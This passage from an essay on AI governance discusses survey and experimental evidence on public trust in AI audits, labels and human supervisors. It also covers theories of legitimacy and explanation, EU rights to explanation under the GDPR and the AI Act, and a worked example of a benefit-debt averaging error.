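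Companies that certified themselves did just as well as commercial auditors, although participants in the 3,002-person experiment valued external audits more. The results may differ because people in a conjoint experiment see the options side by side. The gaps were also wider in Blösser and Weihrauch's pilot, in which each of 302 people rated every type of certifier. But the pilot also named real firms, such as KPMG, so the format may not be the only reason. A shopper normally sees a single label on a product, with nothing beside it to show that someone more independent could have awarded it.

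Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood how an outside audit differs from a company's own declaration. Participants may instead have understood the difference but doubted that an auditor paid by the company is independent. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed insisted that auditors should have no financial ties to the firms they certify, and one wanted a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the public doesn't see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. It describes external auditors' reports as objective, but an auditor who needs the client's business next year has a reason to be lenient.

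Americans may want a different kind of checker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports recent polling in which they prefer independent experts to companies' self-assessment and even to direct testing by the government. In another American poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, 16% would leave the decision to the companies, and 35% weren't sure. The two polls are compatible, since a person can want experts to run the tests and the government to act on the results.

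In Verasight's poll, 43% of respondents thought the rules AI companies propose for their own industry mainly serve the companies, while 9% thought the rules mainly protect the public. A company that designs its own audit standard can expect similar suspicion.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Managing AI is a different job from certifying it, but the answers give some idea of which institutions people trust. The most common answer was "none of the above". The most popular of the other options were partnerships between several countries and partnerships between government and private companies. People who thought oversight was especially important were more likely to choose a partnership of several countries and less likely to choose private firms.

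Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some respondents may have meant it literally, since one in five Americans told Bryson Gillette that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The difference matters for audits because people without an opinion may accept any certifier, while people who distrust all certifiers will ignore every label.

### A clinician in the room

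A human supervisor is another kind of check. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2026, Bracic and colleagues measured how much US adults value a clinician's presence when an AI diagnoses a rash. According to EndoAI (2026), 3,000 respondents each saw six pairs of imaginary visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated their trust in the diagnosis, which produced 36,000 observations. Six features of the visits varied at random, including how well the AI performed compared with doctors and what respondents could learn about its training data.

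| Feature of the visit | Reported increase in the likelihood of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI performs at least as well as a medical professional | 32.5% |
| Clinician present | 18.4% |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator | 11.1% |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1% |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8% |

MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* gives the figure for performance and describes it as a rise in trust. The figure probably refers to choices, like the others, because respondents rated trust from 1 to 5. MacKenzie (2026) reports the effect of a clinician in *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, and *Patient trust in medical AI* gives the effects of approval and certification.

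These reports use percentages, but researchers usually state the results of conjoint experiments in percentage points. Since people chose one visit from each pair, an average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. If half the visits included a clinician, an effect of 18.4 percentage points means people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. If the 18.4% is a relative increase, they chose about 54% and 46%.

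The University of Michigan's headline, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, therefore overstates the result. On either reading, people chose at least two in five of the visits that had no clinician, and the AI's performance mattered more to them than whether a clinician was present. A clinician can also examine the rash, answer questions and write a prescription, so some of the 18.4% may reflect a desire for those services rather than for supervision of the AI.

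People preferred certified AI even though they could read how well it performed. They may not have believed the performance figures without someone to vouch for them, or they may have wanted reassurance about something else, such as privacy. If the effects simply add up, approval by the regulator and certification by the Mayo Clinic would together influence choices slightly more than a clinician. But when respondents explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned approval and certification less often than performance or the clinician, so labels can evidently influence people who wouldn't think to ask for one.

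### A civil servant who makes the decision

People can't switch local authorities the way patients can usually switch doctors. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a system modelled on one that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, then ran an experiment with 223 others.

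Half the participants in the experiment read that the AI alone would decide whether to send the owner a warning letter. The rest read that a civil servant would look at the AI's output and use their own judgement. People rated the AI and civil servant together as more capable and more benevolent than the AI alone, and a further analysis suggested they also saw the pair as having more integrity. Those who thought the decision-maker was capable and had integrity tended to find the process fairer.

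Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Yurrita and colleagues mention two in which adding a human made no clear difference to how fair people found the process. In one, a human supervised every decision, and in the other, a human handled only the cases where the AI was unsure. The civil servant in the newer study had a larger role, because nothing happened until they decided. People may care whether the human makes the decision or only supervises the AI. To test this, researchers would need to vary the human's role within a single experiment.

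Yurrita and colleagues also used the experiment to check what owners had said about explanations in interviews. Of the 21 owners, 20 judged the decision-maker's integrity by how it reached its decisions, and many wanted to know which rule they had broken. Some experiment participants were given a system that checked whether a property met stated conditions, and others were given one that calculated a probability. The type of system made no clear difference to perceived integrity. Yurrita and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. The participants also weren't the owners under suspicion, who have more reason to want a rule they can dispute.

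Six of the 21 owners judged the scenarios partly by their past dealings with public administration. This fits the idea that the Belgians in Kleizen and colleagues' experiments were judging their government as much as its AI.

### Whether people who think AI is unknowable trust audits

Someone who thinks nobody can understand AI has a reason to ignore audits, but these experiments don't show whether people reason this way. De Almeida and colleagues asked participants how well they understood AI themselves, not whether they thought anyone could. People who said they understood AI better trusted MyJob slightly more in the second experiment, but there was no reliable link in the other two.

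The closest evidence comes from the interviews by Scharowski and colleagues. Some participants doubted that auditors could measure what the label promised, and a retired teacher said that terms such as fairness were too subjective to calculate as one would in the natural sciences. Her doubt about whether an audit is possible comes from the vagueness of fairness rather than the complexity of AI, so she might still completely trust an auditor to check whether a system encrypts her data.

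An experiment could tell a random half of participants that even a system's developers can't explain its decisions, then show half of each group a label saying the system has been audited. If belief in unknowability lowers trust in audits, the label should add less trust among people who received the message. Lower trust in the labelled system wouldn't be enough evidence, because the message would probably lower trust in the unlabelled system by just as much. The label might instead add more trust in that group, if people frightened by an inexplicable system are especially glad that someone has examined it.

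Researchers could also vary what the auditor did. People who think no one can understand a system's inner workings may still accept an audit that only tests its behaviour, and a label could describe such an audit in a few words.

### Whether the trust is warranted

A label deserves trust only for what the auditors examined. The Swiss label covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that it does not measure the AI's accuracy, and warned that this could lead to "blind trust". One of its reliability criteria requires the company to safeguard the continuity of the service, but a patient who sees the label on a diagnostic system might reasonably think "reliable" means that the diagnosis is usually right.

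Misunderstandings of this kind seem to be common. Nearly all of the 12 interviewees understood the security criteria, but only two had expected what "fair user interaction" covers. Survey respondents rated that criterion's importance at 81 out of 100, but many of them probably had in mind something the label doesn't promise.

De Almeida and colleagues' participants trusted a label that an invented foundation had awarded to an invented system. They weren't gullible, because they had read that a panel of experts had verified it. But no participant learned that a system had passed narrowly, or had done well on privacy and badly on fairness. The experiments therefore show that announcing a successful audit raises trust, and would have shown this even if the audit had been worthless.

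Research on elections suggests that people pay limited attention to what an audit finds. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, surveyed 2,000 Americans about checks on election results. How officials conducted an audit affected confidence much more than its findings did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. This is partly sensible, since findings are unreliable if the people who produced them were biased or careless. But if the same is true of AI, a company could run an impressive audit, publish moderately bad results and still gain public confidence overall.

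Companies also have reasons to want a favourable audit that have little to do with informing the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that such an audit could help a company defend itself in court and suggest that someone else, such as the user, is to blame. A company that wants an audit for this purpose would prefer an auditor who doesn't look too closely, and customers who see only the label couldn't tell how thorough the audit was.

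A human supervisor can be just as hard to judge from outside. European data protection law treats human intervention as a safeguard, and by Yurrita and colleagues' definition it requires someone with the competence and authority to change the result. Patients and tenants can see that a person is present, but not whether that person ever overrules the machine. When an AI gave wrong advice with an explanation, the medical students tested by Khanna and colleagues accepted it in 79% of cases. Experienced doctors may do better, but a clinician who made the same mistakes would give patients much more reassurance than protection.

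Even a careful, independent expert may be unable to give a clear answer. Suppose an outside auditor reviews an AI company's claim that its newest model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. She might agree, but mainly because the model isn't yet capable of much damage, not because she trusts the company's safeguards. She might also doubt that her tests would expose a dangerous model.

A pass is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed, so the auditor's doubts about the tests matter as much as her verdict. A "low risk" label would fairly summarize her best guess but omit much of what a cautious person needs to know, including that the conclusion might not hold for a more capable model.

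Her review could still be useful. If the company let her see unpublished internal records, she might discover that it monitors its models less closely than its public statements suggest. An expert who could read only those statements could not find that out.

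## What legitimate governance owes a public that is partly mistaken

A certification label raised people's trust in a hiring system that researchers had made up, so trust is poor evidence that a system is trustworthy. Similarly, people's belief that an authority or decision is rightful (perceived legitimacy) is poor evidence that it is justified (normative legitimacy).

People may distrust a sound system. Nearly all the patients surveyed at a Chinese hospital preferred a pharmacist to a robot they had heard was just as good. People may also accept an unsound one. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes research by Fu, Xu and Zhang on "pure" legality in China, meaning formal rules without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Such rules made policies, even the censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate to respondents.

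A system can also work well without being legitimate in either sense. Suppose a lender's scores are accurate because it secretly bought every applicant's medical records. Applicants who found out would rightly object. Abiri gives social media as a real example of good performance without perceived legitimacy. Platforms made publishing much cheaper and easier, yet many people still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for public speech.

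### Why opacity may itself be a defect

Much of the work on why explanations matter to legitimacy draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and re-interviewed 804 of them a year later. People who thought officials had used fair procedures were more likely to see those officials as legitimate, and people who saw the law as legitimate reported breaking it less. Tyler considers a procedure fair, roughly, when people can give their side of the story to someone neutral who treats them with respect. The study did not randomly assign people to fair or unfair treatment, so those who already liked the police may have judged their treatment more kindly.

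Abiri applies this work to AI. If people can't tell why a system acted, even its accurate decisions will look arbitrary to them, so Abiri calls opacity a defect of legitimacy as well as an engineering problem. But because Abiri defines legitimacy as what the public believes, this claim predicts how people will react, and it is sometimes wrong. In the English citizens' juries, nearly everyone chose an unexplained system to match donor kidneys. Abiri's practical demands are more modest than the theory suggests. A company that can't explain each decision could publish stable rules for the system, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and let people request a review.

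Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defends the stronger claim that opacity undermines normative legitimacy. The argument starts from power, which Lazar defines as one-way control. A credit agency, for example, can shape what people buy or rent, but they can't do the same to the agency. Such power threatens people's freedom, their standing as equals and their joint control over their society. Good results may outweigh these threats but don't remove them. Whoever holds the power must also use it properly, under public rules that people can contest, and must have a right to it. The right to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

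Lazar then adds a publicity requirement. "Reasonably competent" members of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these conditions, which they can do only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the proper use of power and "authority" for the right to it, though according to a footnote in *Lecture I* (2024), most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right to power. Here, "normative legitimacy" covers both.

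A government can meet this requirement even if most people are wrong about AI. Most Americans in Searchlight's poll chose a false account of how a chatbot answers questions, but that alone doesn't show that anyone failed to explain it. A government would fail the requirement if a competent person who made an effort still couldn't find out what she needed to know. Lazar thinks she needs to know which rules a model applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike and who is accountable for it, but not how it works inside.

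A government owes explanations mainly to the community, because the community authorises its power. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view as concerning the community's judgement, not individuals' understanding of their own outcomes. That is slightly too strong, since Lazar also includes the people whose freedom a decision restricts. But a government could satisfy much of this duty by explaining a whole system publicly, without writing to each person it affects.

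One of Lazar's examples supports a duty to show who authorised a decision, but not a duty to explain how officials reach decisions. In the example, a town secretly selects 100 special constables to fine people for littering and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar argues that the constable has no authority over you, because you can't check their claim to it. That seems right, but a badge would solve the problem without showing how the constable decides whom to fine. The duty to explain decisions needs separate support, which Lazar finds in the need to hold officials to their own rules.

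### Whether accurate results and expert checks are enough

Most airline passengers couldn't explain how an aircraft's control software works, and few feel wronged by this. They rely on engineers and regulators, and on the fact that planes rarely crash. Similarly, a patient would normally prefer a treatment that doctors can't explain to a slightly less effective one that they can. On this view, insisting on reasons that the public can follow could lead to deaths, and would give most people information they never asked for.

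Lazar replies that the same argument would justify a wise and kindly dictator. The comparison is unfair to hospitals, because patients can usually refuse treatment, while a dictator's subjects can't refuse to be ruled. Lazar's better reply is that people reasonably accept unexplained medicine because researchers can test it in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. These conditions often fail elsewhere. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicted another arrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been arrested again.

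Lending falls in between. A lender learns which of its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it rejects three in ten, it has no direct evidence of whether it was wrong about those three, who are the people most likely to complain. It also wants to make money from applicants, so its interests only partly match theirs. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry made a similar distinction when they doubted that accuracy meant much in hiring.

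Expert checks are a stronger alternative to explanation than accuracy figures a company publishes about itself. An auditor with access to the data can discover things that no applicant could learn from a letter. Lazar allows for this, and accepts that an army may explain its use of AI to elected representatives in private, since a public explanation would help the enemy. Expert checks can therefore replace a public explanation of a model's inner workings, but someone still has to tell citizens who appointed the experts, what they tested and what happens when a system fails.

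People may also object to who writes the rules. A company could publish clear rules and hire strict auditors and still have no right to decide what millions of people may say online. Abiri thinks fair procedures inside a company can't supply that right. Abiri's earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2025), proposes that citizens help write the principles that govern AI systems. Whether or not this would work, it addresses the objection about who writes the rules, which evidence of accuracy could not resolve.

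### Whether a demand based on a false belief counts

Suppose many voters want a law requiring chatbot companies to publish their answer databases. The example is invented but plausible, since a database lookup was the most popular explanation of how chatbots work in Searchlight's poll. A language model has no such database, so the law would achieve nothing.

The case for ignoring the demand is that meeting it wouldn't give these voters what they want. It would also use money that could have gone to a useful check, and people who hadn't made the mistake would share the cost. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations*, find a subtler version of this problem in the law, where courts and regulators want a story about what a decision-maker noticed, thought and did. They argue that people expect such stories from AI because fiction, above all Isaac Asimov's robot stories, taught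 them that machines reason like people. They think this belief is probably wrong, and that regulation based on it will require something AI can't provide.

Today's chatbots make the mistake harder to notice because they readily explain their reasoning, and those explanations may be false. A regulator who accepts one may think the public's demand for explanation has been met.

There are good reasons to count public demand for oversight and explanation even when it rests partly on mistaken beliefs. Democracies don't make people pass a test before they vote, and plenty of well-informed people hold political views for bad reasons. Companies also cause some of the public's ignorance, and a firm that keeps its system secret is in a weak position to dismiss critics for misunderstanding it. Officials can also be wrong about which beliefs are false, particularly about AI, where experts disagree about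 how much anyone understands and a correct answer can be out of date two years later.

Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate people's worry from the remedy they propose. The voters who want the database published presumably want to know where a false answer came from and who should correct it. That is reasonable whether or not they are right about how chatbots work. Officials don't owe them the proposed law, but they do owe them a serious response to that concern and an honest explanation of why the law wouldn't help.

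Officials could also test how much of a demand depends on the mistake. They could tell a random half of a survey sample how chatbots produce answers, then ask everyone which rules they want. Support for publishing databases should fall in the informed half. Support for regulation in general might hardly change. American students who had just taken a course in AI wanted government regulation about as much as the public did, but they differed from the public in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

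The hard case is a public that has heard the evidence and still demands something harmful, such as a ban on a cancer-screening system that saves lives. Voters' persistence doesn't make their factual claim true, but their objection may no longer rest on that claim. They may, for example, not want a private company to run the screening. Officials should at least find out why voters object before deciding that they are confused.

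### Whether officials may reassure without informing

Some people would be better off if they worried less. A patient who refuses an accurate scan because the software seems mysterious may die of a cancer the scan would have found. If a friendly diagram persuades her to have the scan, she gains a great deal, even if she learns almost nothing. An official could fairly ask why software should be different from the rest of medicine, since every explanation leaves things out and doctors calm frightened patients all the time without teaching them biochemistry.

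The diagram would reassure the patient just as much if the system were bad, so it gives her no reason to trust the software more than she did before. Any confidence it adds is a mistake that the hospital has caused. That mistake may happen to lead her to the right choice, but another hospital can cause the same one in patients who ought to refuse.

Lazar defines explaining as giving people what they need for a justified understanding, and says that a feeling of understanding isn't enough. An agency that sends out empty explanations may also take longer to notice its own errors, because people who feel reassured complain less, and complaints are one way that institutions discover faults. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and hold consultations that change nothing. If the public finds out, it could trust those organisations less than before.

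A useful test is whether the agency could have sent the same message if its system were faulty. "Our software considers many factors" fails, because faulty software can consider many factors too. "In a trial with 10,000 patients, the software missed 4 cancers in 100 and radiologists missed 7" passes, provided it is true. This second message is also simple, and a frightened patient may find it more comforting than the diagram. Officials can use plain words, leave out technical detail and be kind, and Tyler's research suggests that kindness matters a lot to people. But they shouldn't try to inspire more confidence than the facts support.

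### Whether resignation amounts to consent

A man dislikes how a social network uses his data but clicks "accept" because he thinks refusing would change nothing. Draper and Turow call this attitude digital resignation, though the company would like to count him as a willing customer.

There is a case for treating reluctant agreement as consent. Adults often agree to things they don't like. A tenant who thinks the rent is too high still consents to the lease, and if courts cancelled every reluctant agreement, it would be hard for anyone to rent a flat. The man knew roughly what he was giving up and decided that seeing his friends' photos was worth it. Insisting that he didn't really consent overrules his choice, which is also disrespectful.

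Lazar doubts that such clicks carry much moral weight. Consent makes something permissible only if the person had a reasonable alternative, and giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to count as one. The man's data may also let the company draw conclusions about friends who never agreed to anything, and he had no right to agree for them.

The tenant's case is different because she could have rented elsewhere, so her signature shows she preferred this flat at this price to the others she could get. The man would have clicked "accept" whether he mildly approved of the company's practices or hated them, so his click shows very little about what he wants. People can consent reluctantly, but someone who thinks he has no alternative isn't really choosing.

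The user may be wrong about having no choice. Perhaps the network offers a version that collects much less data. If the company showed him this option clearly and he ignored it, his acceptance comes closer to consent. If the option was seven steps deep in a menu, the company can't fairly use his mistake to defend itself. To find out how many of its users consent, it could offer both versions side by side at the same price and see how many switch.

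Consent matters even less when the state uses AI. People on benefits can't take their claim to a rival welfare agency, so the agency can't infer from their continued claims whether they approve of its software. Its right to use the software has to come from legislation and from rules that people can contest. Resignation is still a problem because resigned claimants don't report mistakes. Abiri suggests a public register of appeals and their outcomes. If it showed that half of all appeals succeed, people who had assumed that complaining was pointless would have a reason to change their minds, though if almost none succeeded, they might be right.

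### What European law offers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have largely settled the question.

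The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, she could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

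The second ruling, in February 2025, involved a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recounts that the credit company refused to explain and cited trade secrets, among other defences. The Court required it to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles" it had actually used to reach her result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

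This is close to what people have asked for in interviews. It also suits a public that is partly mistaken, because an applicant can dispute, say, an unpaid bill from 2022 without knowing what a neural network is.

BEUC also thinks explanations should help consumers recognise when a company has broken the law, for instance by using biased data. That would be valuable, but a lender has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself, and the letter one applicant receives can't show whether the lender treats women worse than men. Discovering that requires data on many cases and someone with the power to demand it.

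The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes, judging people's creditworthiness. The decision must have serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove the harm first, so she can ask for an explanation even if her theory of the system is mistaken.

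Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The clearest such case is a decision a person makes with help from AI, because the GDPR's rules cover solely automated decisions. If a loan officer considers a score and then refuses the loan, that decision might fall outside the GDPR's rules but inside Article 86. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap, since an officer who nearly always follows the score draws strongly on it.

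It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the starting date that a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave for Article 86. But in July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law that postponed several parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III. The amendment didn't change the starting date of Article 86, so the article is formally in force. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

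Another amended provision weakens the position further. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act generally applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that. This covers every system that judges people in December 2026. On a plain reading, a rejected borrower probably can't yet enforce Article 86, and she might never be able to if her lender keeps an old model unchanged. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems don't change. A court could read these provisions more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

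### One benefit debt, worked through

In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits, many of them wrongly. Lazar uses the scandal to show why explanations matter, because an explanation revealed that the system averaged people's income, a rule it should not have applied. A hypothetical case in an EU country shows how averaging goes wrong and what different remedies can do.

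Marta and Paul each earn €1,000 every two weeks for half a year, or €13,000 in total. Each then loses their job and claims a benefit of €600 every two weeks for the rest of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each euro of earnings above €100 in the same two weeks. They earn nothing while they claim, so they are entitled to the full €600.

The agency's software sees only their yearly earnings from the tax office. It divides €13,000 by the year's 26 two-week periods and assumes that they earned €500 in each one. On that assumption, they should have received

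600 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = €400

for each of the 13 periods when they claimed. The software concludes that the agency overpaid each of them by €200 thirteen times, and automatically sends each a demand for €2,600. In fact they owe nothing.

Marta thinks the system is too complicated for anyone to understand. Paul, who thinks he understands it, believes the software checked his payslips one by one and found a mistake in his claim, so he starts to pay.

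| | Marta, who thinks nobody can know | Paul, who wrongly thinks he knows |
|---|---|---|
| Individual explanation | Gives her a calculation that she can redo and dispute | Corrects his mistake, but he sees no need to ask for it |
| External audit | Can get her debt cancelled even if she distrusts auditors | Can get his debt cancelled even though he suspects nothing |
| Right of appeal | Lets her win with payslips, without understanding the software | Lets him win too, but he has no reason to use it |

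An explanation helps Marta if it includes the actual division. Even if she suspects that the agency made up its reasons, she can check the arithmetic herself and see that it ignores the months when she had no work. Paul would learn even more from it, since it contradicts what he believes. But under the GDPR, people have to request information about the logic of a decision already made, and Paul won't. BEUC wants companies and agencies to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and people like Paul are a strong argument for this.

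A vague explanation, even a true one, could strengthen Paul's false belief that someone had looked at his payslips. The letter might state, for example, that the agency "compared your claim with your official income records".

An external audit doesn't depend on what either of them believes. An auditor could pick 500 debts at random, ask for payslips and see how many debts were real. The auditor has to check the debts themselves, because an audit of whether the software follows the agency's rule would find no errors. The software divides by 26 correctly, but the rule itself is the problem. Even a good audit report may not reassure Marta, because she thinks auditors can't understand the system either. The audit will still have protected her, which matters much more than reassuring her.

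An appeal lets someone look at the facts of one case. The tribunal doesn't have to understand the software, because the payslips show what Marta earned and when. She can therefore win even if she believes the system is unknowable. That belief would stop her only if she also thought appealing was pointless.

Appeals do little to correct a bad rule if each one fixes only a single debt. Suppose the agency sends 10,000 people the same wrong demand, 5% of them appeal, and all who appeal win. The agency cancels 500 debts but still wrongly demands €24.7 million from the other 9,500 people. It may also cite the low number of appeals as a sign that people accept the system.

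Marta's belief would be closer to the truth if the agency had used a large neural network to estimate her earnings. An official might then be unable to say exactly why the estimate was €500, and could tell her only which changes in her records would have lowered it. The explanation would be less useful, but the audit and the appeal would work almost as well, since both compare the result with payslips. Whatever software it used, the agency could protect both claimants by asking for payslips before demanding money and rechecking every similar debt whenever one appeal succeeded.
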